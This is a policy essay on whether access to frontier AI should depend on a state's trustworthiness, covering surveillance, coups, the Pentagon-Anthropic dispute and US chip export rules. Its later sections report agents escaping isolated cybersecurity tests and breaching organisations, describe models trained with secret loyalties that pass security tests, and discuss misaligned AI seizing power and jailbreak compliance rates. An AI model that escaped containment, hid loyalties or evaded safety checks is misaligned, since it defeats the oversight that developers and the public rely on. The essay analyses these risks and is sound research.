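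Developers train frontier language models on huge amounts of text from the open internet, including political discussion that Chinese sites delete. If uncensored foreign data reduces a censor's blind spots, as Yang's result suggests, a foreign frontier model may already have far fewer of them. The information problem would then be a reason to keep such models away from the police, rather than a reason to worry less. This is an inference from an experiment on an older kind of model, and restricting access would achieve little if an open-weight model that anyone can download were good enough.

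Predicting who threatens a regime is also difficult. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It would flag about ten threats and 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be dangerous. Stricter criteria would spare more innocent people but miss more threats. They conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible, even with better AI.

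A regime doesn't need a perfect system, though. Suppose a second, equally accurate system rechecks everyone the first has flagged. If the two systems' errors are independent, the 10,000 false alarms fall to about 100. Police forces lack the staff to investigate 10,000 people properly, and capable language models might relieve that shortage. The real gain would be smaller, because the two systems would share some errors and people would learn to avoid whatever signals they used. But a ruler who is willing to jail innocent people can tolerate many false alarms.

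Much repression requires no prediction. In 2022, during a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their covid health codes red. No control on frontier AI would have prevented this, because the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop and needed only a phone app and a database.

### Military and cyber use

The military argument is more direct. Anthropic says that when a model gets better at targeting, coordinating drones or finding software flaws, the regime that controls it can deploy the new capability within weeks. Its main example is a hypothetical based on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. The company gave selected partners access to the model in April 2026. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first,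 Anthropic argues, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

A lack of domestic checks could make powerful AI more dangerous in an authoritarian state. No court, legislature or newspaper could delay its deployment, and the developer could hardly refuse to hand over its model. Other countries might also take years to find out about the deployment, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

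There is only weak evidence that authoritarian governments would turn AI models into weapons faster than democracies would. Anthropic doesn't compare how long each takes to do this. The Chinese army's purchases of commercial models show that it is adopting AI, but the armed forces of democracies are adopting it too. Farrell's point about missing criticism may also apply to armies, since officers who are afraid to report failures may deploy something that doesn't work. This could still endanger neighbouring countries, because a government that overrates its weapons may be more willing to start a war.

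Much of the argument would also apply to a hostile democracy that got a powerful hacking tool first. Authoritarian rule adds secrecy and removes people who could say no, but it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from these features and how much from rivalry.

In this case, at least, the danger comes from the frontier model itself. A tool for finding unknown vulnerabilities is most valuable before defenders have found and fixed them. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Restrictions that delay a rival by a few months can therefore be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. A similar delay would matter much less for facial recognition, because last year's software still recognises most faces.

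### Dictatorship without an end

Totalitarian regimes demand complete subservience from their people, and most have survived only a few decades, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what could make such a regime last much longer.

Caplan's answer is succession. A new leader may not share the founder's zeal. Khrushchev, for example, dismantled parts of Stalin's system. A regime could try to keep potential successors away from foreign influences, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. Caplan therefore wrote on Econlib (2005) that the main technological danger was anything that solves the problem of succession. He thought the main political danger was a move towards world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

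80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists technologies that have raised concern, including better surveillance, ways to engineer behaviour, and ways to extend leaders' lives. Law recounts that in September 2025 a live microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described how AI could preserve a ruler's goals after the ruler's death. AI systems as capable as people could store a detailed record of those goals, run the institutions that pursue them, and compare copies of themselves to correct any drift. They thought such an institution could last for millions of years if no outside force was strong enough to overthrow it. The same mechanism could preserve a democratic constitution, but it is more frightening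 in a dictatorship because the goals might be one person's and nobody could vote to change them.

In both accounts, the dictator would need AI that reliably keeps to his goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. He would also have to dominate a large part of the world and eliminate his rivals. 80,000 Hours takes the danger seriously but calls this "a tall order" and notes that no totalitarian state has come close. A small autocracy is very unlikely to manage it with rented compute, so the argument justifies withholding frontier AI from great powers, if it justifies withholding it from anyone.

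A permanent dictatorship would harm so many generations that even a small reduction in its probability might justify an expensive restriction. But this reasoning could support almost any policy, so advocates of restriction need to show that it lowers the probability. Restriction might instead raise the probability. Caplan argues that contact with freer countries helps undermine totalitarian rule, and a country that loses access to foreign technology may also lose some of that contact.

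Foreign chatbots are one form of contact. Roberts told Truex that China can block ChatGPT, which leaves most people using domestic models such as DeepSeek, although some with technical skills get around the block. Pan had used DeepSeek to help relatives plan a visit to the Great Wall, and it deleted the entire conversation when Mao Zedong came up. Because Beijing's block already cuts off most users, an American developer that bars everyone in China mainly affects people who would have evaded the block, leaving them with models like DeepSeek. These may be the people who most want uncensored answers.

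Citizens' access to these models probably wouldn't threaten the regime much, however. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian governments mainly fear information that shows citizens what others know and are likely to do, because it makes collective action possible. A chatbot's private answer can inform one person without telling anyone else that she knows. The case for access is stronger if it rests on how much the models help citizens with their work, health and education.

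### Exporting repression

Repressive technology can also cross borders. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined facial-recognition deals made between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, it counted 238 export deals by China and 211 by the United States, although its introduction gives 201 and 128. Autocracies and weak democracies accounted for 45% of China's deals but only 23% of America's. These countries were more likely to import from China in years of greater political unrest. The paper found no similar bias towards such countries in American exports of facial recognition or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies.

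Autocracies and weak democracies in the data made about three-quarters of their import deals with suppliers outside China. They averaged 9.4 deals each, of which 2.3 were with China. These counts don't show how large the deals were or what the buyers did with the equipment, but a policy aimed only at China would not cover most of the recorded deals.

Repression at home seems to help Chinese firms sell abroad. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues followed companies that won their first public-security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years these companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and had become about three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for commercial customers.

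The researchers suggest that Chinese firms owe their advantage partly to their government's demand for surveillance and its large datasets. Withholding frontier chips would not remove either of these. Anthropic's paper suggests that chip access still has an indirect effect, because China can spare more of its own older chips for data centres abroad if it has American chips to use at home. That might matter if repressive governments start buying censorship systems built on language models, but the recorded trade is in facial recognition.

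### Which controls the arguments support

The military and cyber argument supports denying states access to frontier AI, because the newest model can itself be a weapon and even a short delay is useful. This argument is strongest for hostile states with capable armed forces, whatever their form of government. The argument about permanent dictatorship also supports denial, but only for a state that could come to dominate others, and as a precaution against an unlikely disaster.

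The export argument supports only controls on surveillance equipment and the software that runs it. Those controls should cover sellers in democracies too, since China accounts for a minority of the deals.

The evidence on enforcers comes from facial recognition, so it too supports only equipment controls so far. Withholding frontier models on this ground means relying on a forecast that the models will replace analysts and soldiers. A supplier that believes this forecast should apply it to friendly autocracies as well as to China.

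## Whether democracies and their companies pose the same dangers

If an elected president or the head of an AI company could misuse powerful AI in the same way as a dictator, a rule that screens only foreign autocracies would not protect against misuse at home.

### Seizing power inside a democracy

Coups in established democracies are rare, partly because they need the cooperation of many people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove that need in three ways.

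- **Loyal replacements.** A head of government or a general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalties.** The leaders of an AI project could train a hidden loyalty into a model. It would pass its security tests and act for them later, once it was running military robots, for example.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives could keep for themselves models far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning, and build up power until they could take over.

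None of these dangers requires an authoritarian state. A president already commands the armed forces and could lawfully order their automation. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty at any company where few people can check how the model was trained.

Even a security policy adopted for good reasons could result in exclusive access. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Screening may catch dangerous capabilities, but it could also give some officials up to a month with a capability that outsiders lack. Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems among several parties, which is in tension with restricting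 them.

All of this is a forecast, as is the automated dictatorship that Anthropic fears. Democracies also start with an advantage, because judges, journalists and opposition politicians don't work for the plotters, who can't simply replace them. But a democracy has more to lose, because a president who automated the police could end free government, whereas a dictator who did so would be keeping power he already has.

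### Amodei's ranking

Dario Amodei, whose company campaigns for tighter controls on China, also thinks the danger extends beyond autocracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, from most to least worrying:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, autocratic government and high-tech surveillance.
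2. Democracies that are competitive in AI.
3. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres but don't develop frontier models.
4. AI companies.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as finding it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies like his own among the dangers. These companies control data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. Amodei ranks them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

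Amodei worries more about a democracy that builds frontier models, which he ranks second, than about an autocracy that hosts chips, which he ranks third. The autocracy could seize the data centre and run the models in it, but it couldn't develop better ones. Apart from China, then, his ranking follows capability more than form of government, which is awkward for a rule based on regime type.

He still wants democracies to have powerful AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have it. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn on it. He worries that because AI tools need very few operators, a government might bypass the safeguards that stop it from using its army and intelligence services against its own citizens. He would therefore ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He accepts that autonomous weapons have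 legitimate uses, and The Decoder reports that his main concern about them is too few "fingers on the button".

The Decoder adds that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that autocracy is the wrong criterion because it describes how a state treats its own people, whereas other countries should ask whether that state is aggressive beyond its borders.

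This objection works well against the military argument, since some democracies have often used force abroad. It is weaker against the argument about permanent dictatorship, because outsiders can reasonably care about the people who would live under one.

### When nobody gave the order

In all these cases, somebody misuses an AI system that follows its instructions. Developers may also lose control of a system, which then acts in ways that nobody wanted. A system that breaks out of its developer's network can do the same damage no matter who built it.

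Proposals to guard against loss of control tend to define danger by what a model can do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a system catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm, can substantially help to develop a system that can, or could be modified to do either. The definition does not depend on the developer's nationality.

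The best-known incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks independently) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

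These incidents show that a developer in a trusted country can't be assumed to control what it builds. They don't prove that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones, because American companies run some of the most capable agents and made these failures public, whereas a similar failure in China might have stayed secret.

Regime type could still matter indirectly. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong argued that anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the systems with a lot of power and can't easily use people to control them at the same time. This would make it easier for a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its makers', to take power for itself. A dictator who replaced his police with AI to prevent disobedience would run a similar risk, because he would have fewer people who might notice that the AI had stopped following orders.

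### Safety practice in the United States and China

If the danger depends on how carefully developers work, a supplier should compare their safety practices directly. Anthropic's *2028* gives figures that favour American companies. As of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

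Anthropic also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. An independent assessment in April 2026 similarly found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, refused requests related to weapons of mass destruction far less often than American frontier models did.

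Such a large gap is unlikely to be an accident, but the evidence for it has limits. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and Anthropic competes with the developers it criticises. The 94% figure comes from testing one jailbreaking technique on one DeepSeek model, released in May 2025. The count of three in 13 covers only published results, so it treats a developer that tests its models but keeps the results private the same as one that does no testing.

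Refusal rates also measure only how easily a user can get harmful help from a model. They are weak evidence of whether an agent will stay inside a test environment, and refusals don't protect anyone from a government that has the weights. Anthropic points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight Chinese model can remove any safeguards it has. This makes the release policy at least as important as the refusal rate.

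China does more through regulation than these figures suggest. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers of AI services offered to the public that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists loss of control among the risks of AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments, one of which was to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

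Froman pointed out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in June 2026. California does require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

However, much of the Chinese assessment concerns political content, and a model can pass it by refusing to discuss the Tiananmen massacre while still helping with a cyberattack. The Interim Measures also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during internal testing, as the American ones did. American developers have the better published record on misuse by users, but neither country's record gives outsiders much assurance about agents used inside a company.

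### Does distrust cause the race?

Anthropic's strongest argument for a long lead over China is that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The opposing view is that suspicion creates this pressure. Each side hurries because it expects the other to misuse a victory, and takes the other's hurry as confirmation that it was right to be suspicious.

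A model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), has room for both arguments. In a version with two developers, each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the higher score wins. Each developer values the outcomes as follows:

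- 1 if it wins without a disaster.
- 1 − e if its rival wins without a disaster.
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a developer doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and both sides know it. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore cut its safety and overtake if

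s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can be no safer than Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. If Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.8, its safety level is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.4 raises safety to 0.5.

Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation. Export controls that doubled America's lead would make the race no safer if they also doubled how much Beijing minded an American victory. Whether they have done so is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model. But a policy that publicly names China as the state that must not win is likely to increase China's enmity, and supporters of the controls rarely count this as a drawback.

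The model leaves out rivalry within countries. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, so a two-year lead over China wouldn't remove the pressure on either company to release first. The model also treats enmity as a preference, when it may be an accurate judgement of a rival. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, and the countries that trusted it to comply should have been more suspicious.

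Even a careful government with no hostile intentions may race to develop AI. Barnett notes that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint needs international verification. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage. That could be right if the weaker side has a greater need for a deal, but a country that is far behind may refuse any limit that would keep it behind.

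### When a trusted state's checks weaken

A rule based on trust needs some way to respond when a trusted state changes. The United States is a current example. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks country experts, typically five or more for each indicator, to rate political systems. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, put the United States at 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, when it ranked 51st of 179 countries. This was by far the country's largest one-year fall in data going back to 1789. Only 36 of 25,464 yearly country scores show a larger drop.

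The United States declined most in the institutions that would have to stop a leader from misusing AI. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) singled out four indicators of checks on the executive, including whether the legislature investigates wrongdoing in practice, and found that the United States had declined on all of them. Its executive oversight also deteriorated more than any other country's. Its election scores hardly moved, because V-Dem rates elections only in election years. Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem called the 2026 midterm elections a critical test.

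Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* compares V-Dem's score with two other ratings, which fell much less.

| Rating | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0–10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

All three show a change in the same direction, but its size depends heavily on what each one measures. Pew also notes that some academics have criticised such ratings and others have defended them.

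A rule that gave frontier AI only to countries scoring at least 0.6 on V-Dem's index would have included the United States in 2024 and excluded it in 2025, on V-Dem's best estimate, while still including Italy, at 0.64. But V-Dem's uncertainty range for the American score runs from 0.51 to 0.62, so the United States may still have qualified in 2025. A Freedom House threshold of 80 would have included the United States in both years, so officials who want a particular answer could get it by choosing the index.

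A fixed list of trusted countries avoids this problem but does not reflect real changes in those countries. Regular reviews would help with foreign buyers, especially when their access is hosted. They would not constrain the supplier state, which already has the technology and is unlikely to write a rule that could disqualify it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested American checks more directly. Anthropic tried to stop the military from using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk, the government has defended the designation as lawful and based on national security concerns.

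The government also has a serious argument of principle, which is that a company able to decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out would have a power that democracies normally keep for elected officials. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor its representatives chose Anthropic's executives. Froman thinks events have already settled the question in the government's favour. Amodei's own ranking, which counts AI companies among the dangers, gives the argument some support.

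But "lawful" may allow a great deal. Amodei points out that the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could infer the loyalties of millions of citizens from the recordings. Until Congress closes such gaps, the only limits may be those in suppliers' contracts.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked it on 26 March, finding evidence of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" against a company that had criticised the government in the press (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another statute, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now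 to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

In August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which didn't fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that the company was still a designated risk. The parallel designation may explain how he could say so without openly defying the court.

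The dispute is evidence that American checks on government still work to some extent, since a company in China could hardly have sued its army and won a public ruling. It is also evidence of their limits, since the judges in Washington seemed reluctant to question a claim of national security. A developer's refusal could provide some of the restraint that a soldier's refusal used to provide, but only while the government has no other developer to turn to.

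## How export rules for AI chips sort countries

American officials decide where AI chips may go by using lists of countries, not a democracy index. BIS, the US export-control office, keeps these lists for controlled goods of every kind, from missile parts to thermal cameras. The third premise of the case for trust-based access is that such lists identify the states that would misuse powerful AI.

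### The country groups

Country Group A holds favoured destinations, and Country Group D holds destinations that worry the US government. Each group has numbered columns, and a country can appear in several columns or in both groups. Columns A:1 to A:4 follow the membership of four international arrangements whose members coordinate their export controls. A:1 follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, and A:4 follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to notes in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS leaves Russia out of A:1, and China, Russia and Belarus out of A:4, although they are members.

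National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes Country Group A:5 as generally reserved for close American allies and partners, which can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. The group is not based on membership in an international export control regime.

The table below matches the groups that matter most for chips to the five meanings of "trusted". The last column is an interpretation, since BIS doesn't use those categories.

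| Group | What puts a country in it | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, with exceptions | Ability to guard technology |
| A:5 | A US judgement that it is a close ally or partner | Alignment |
| D:1 | US national-security concerns | Alignment and intentions |
| D:4 | US concerns about missile technology | Intentions |
| D:5 | A US arms embargo | Intentions in some countries, weak guarding in others |

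None of the country groups is based on whether courts or voters could stop a ruler from misusing a technology, or on whether a promise would survive a change of government.

D:4 and D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons, come close to the three-place form of trust, because each concerns what a country might do with one kind of technology. The chip rules are less precise because they apply the existing country groups to a different technology. In October 2023 BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, a column for some further partners. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists 45 such destinations. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) needed a licence for AI chips because it was in D:4, which concerns missiles. Mongolia and Moldova, where voters have replaced governments,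 also needed one, as did Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Officials would presume denial of licence applications for Macau and the countries in D:5, and approval for the rest.

D:5 therefore matters most, and the strictest rules also apply to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country. Katten names 24 countries in the group as of November 2026, while National Law Review (2026) counts 22. Katten's list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen and the Central African Republic, which are there because they are violent or unstable. The embargoes on Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are mainly meant to keep weapons from militias. Several durable autocracies are not in the group, including Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Vietnam, Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan.

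These oddities matter little for the military argument. The hostile states with capable armed forces are all in D:5, and including Haiti has little effect because few buyers there would order a thousand AI chips. The rule does hinder a Lebanese company that wants to rent a large amount of compute in Germany, because it applies based on where the company is headquartered. The list is poorly suited to the argument about repression, since it leaves out governments that have both the money to buy large AI systems and opponents they want to surveil.

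### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the 18 destinations that needed no licence: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Officials would, by default, deny licences for embargoed countries such as China and Russia.

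About 150 countries fell in between. Officials would presume approval for exports to these countries up to a national cap, which Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* gives as 50,000 advanced chips in total from 2025 to 2027. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. A trusted company in one of these countries could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years, according to Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*. Small orders were exempt from the system, so each customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance, the US measure of chip power) a year without a licence, or about 1,700 of the leading chips of the time.

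The rule also limited where big cloud companies could put their chips. A company from the United States or a favoured country could get one authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, but it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and favoured countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country.

The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China and Russia through third countries, including friendly ones. Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* says countries were placed in the middle group because they did not regulate exports to China and allowed Chinese investment in critical infrastructure. Both reasons concern how a country guards technology and aligns with the United States, and they put Switzerland and Poland in the same category as Saudi Arabia and Egypt. All 18 favoured destinations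 were democracies, so the top group resembled a list based on regime type, but it left out dozens of other democracies.

Israelis quickly objected that their companies would have to wait for licences although some of the affected chipmakers designed their products in Israel. The rules may have caused more political offence than practical harm, since Yair Geva, an Israeli technology lawyer, told Globes that most orders by Israeli universities, hospitals and companies were small enough to be exempt. The United States had promised to defend Poland, Romania and Hungary through NATO, but gave them no exemption for AI chips. Ukraine was also in the middle set.

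In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which it called "overly complex" and "overly bureaucratic". Morrison Foerster reports that industry and American partners and allies had protested against the rule. Globes credits a campaign by Nvidia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in particular. The two monarchies had more to offer the new president than a country like Moldova did. BIS went back to enforcing the older licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 for the next year and a half, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

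### The rule of November 2026

The replacement has no worldwide ranking of countries. It requires a licence in some situations based on the buyer's country and in others based on the buyer's customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from Macau or a D:5 country remote access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A company is from one of these places if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there.

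A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, compared with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s. BIS reasons that this much compute can train or run models useful for weapons design and cyber-espionage. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let each customer import per year without a licence.

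Sellers must do much of the enforcement. A seller must be able to show BIS how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide the information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. Splitting the chips between sites doesn't avoid the rule if the sites share work as a single system. A data centre that was already serving restricted companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and officials will decide applications case by case.

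This part of the rule covers only chips outside the United States. A Chinese company could rent the same chips in Texas without triggering it, as National Law Review points out. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has clear legal authority over rented compute. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this authority, but Congress has not passed it.

Buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence for advanced chips because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will be diverted. Officials will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) notes that an earlier press report of the plan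 also named Norway and South Africa.

The Singaporean government objected by defending the country's trustworthiness. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, quotes a spokesperson who cited the country's "strong rule of law" and denied that Singapore condones companies using it to evade other countries' laws. Strong courts are evidence about domestic constraints, but BIS was worried about whether chips would leave the country, so both Singapore and BIS could be right.

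American-owned buyers in these five countries don't need a licence. This makes some sense as a precaution against diversion, since American prosecutors can reach an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, who must wait for a licence to buy the same chips. The exemption doesn't cover rented compute, so an American company that rents more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to Chinese firms needs a licence like any other company.

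BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs. These factories must treat many powerful chips as controlled unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. A designer based outside A:1, A:5 and Taiwan can't become "authorized". Israel, a close American partner, is in neither group, and Holland & Knight warns that the rule will immediately disrupt Israeli designers that BIS hasn't already approved. The UAE joined A:5 in July 2026, so an Emirati designer would meet the location requirement. Israel also wasn't among the 45 destinations that needed import licences in 2023, so an Israeli company may now find it easier to buy advanced chips than to have its own designs made in Taiwan.

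Lastly, BIS warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower place in the country groups. It may also put companies involved on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need special permission to buy American goods. The threat ties a country's status to its behaviour, which gives governments a reason to improve their controls. But BIS alone decides what counts as tolerating evasion, and a country with weak customs could lose its place even if it had no bad intentions.

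### One order of 1,000 chips

If a supplier receives an order for 1,000 H100s (about 15.8 million TPP), its obligations depend on who is buying the chips and who will use them.

| Buyer and user | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese operator with no customers from D:5 countries | No | Japan is not a licence destination, but the supplier must document the operator's customer checks |
| Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia | Yes, case by case | Diversion risk |
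| US-owned operator in Malaysia | No | American parent; the supplier reports monthly |
| UAE government agency or approved company | No | On the approved list |
| Any other company in the UAE | Yes | Not on the approved list |
| Chinese operator in China | Yes | D:5 country |
| Japanese operator renting all 1,000 chips to a Chinese firm | Yes, case by case | More than 12 million TPP for a company from a D:5 country |

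The rules are stricter for the UAE than for Malaysia in one respect. Any American-owned company can import the chips into Malaysia without a licence, but only the American companies that BIS has listed can import them into the UAE without one. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

For China, the review policy depends on the chip. Officials normally presume denial for direct sales to D:5 countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception for some less powerful chips going to China, which opened the way for sales of the H200. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, so an order for H100s would probably get case-by-case review too, while an order for 1,000 B200s would still face a presumption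 of denial. On paper, then, buyers in Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur could both get case-by-case review for H100s, though the Malaysian buyer's chances are presumably much better.

The Japanese operator might try to stay under the threshold by renting only 700 of its chips to the Chinese firm, for a total of about 11.1 million TPP (700 × 15,832). That would avoid the new control but perhaps not an older one. BIS maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a company from a D:5 country uses more than half of a data centre's total compute. National Law Review is openly incredulous at the claim that this was already the law. Under BIS's reading, the operator would need a licence if it has only these 1,000 chips, because the Chinese firm would be using 70% of them. In a centre with 2,000 chips, the firm's share would be 35% and neither control would apply.

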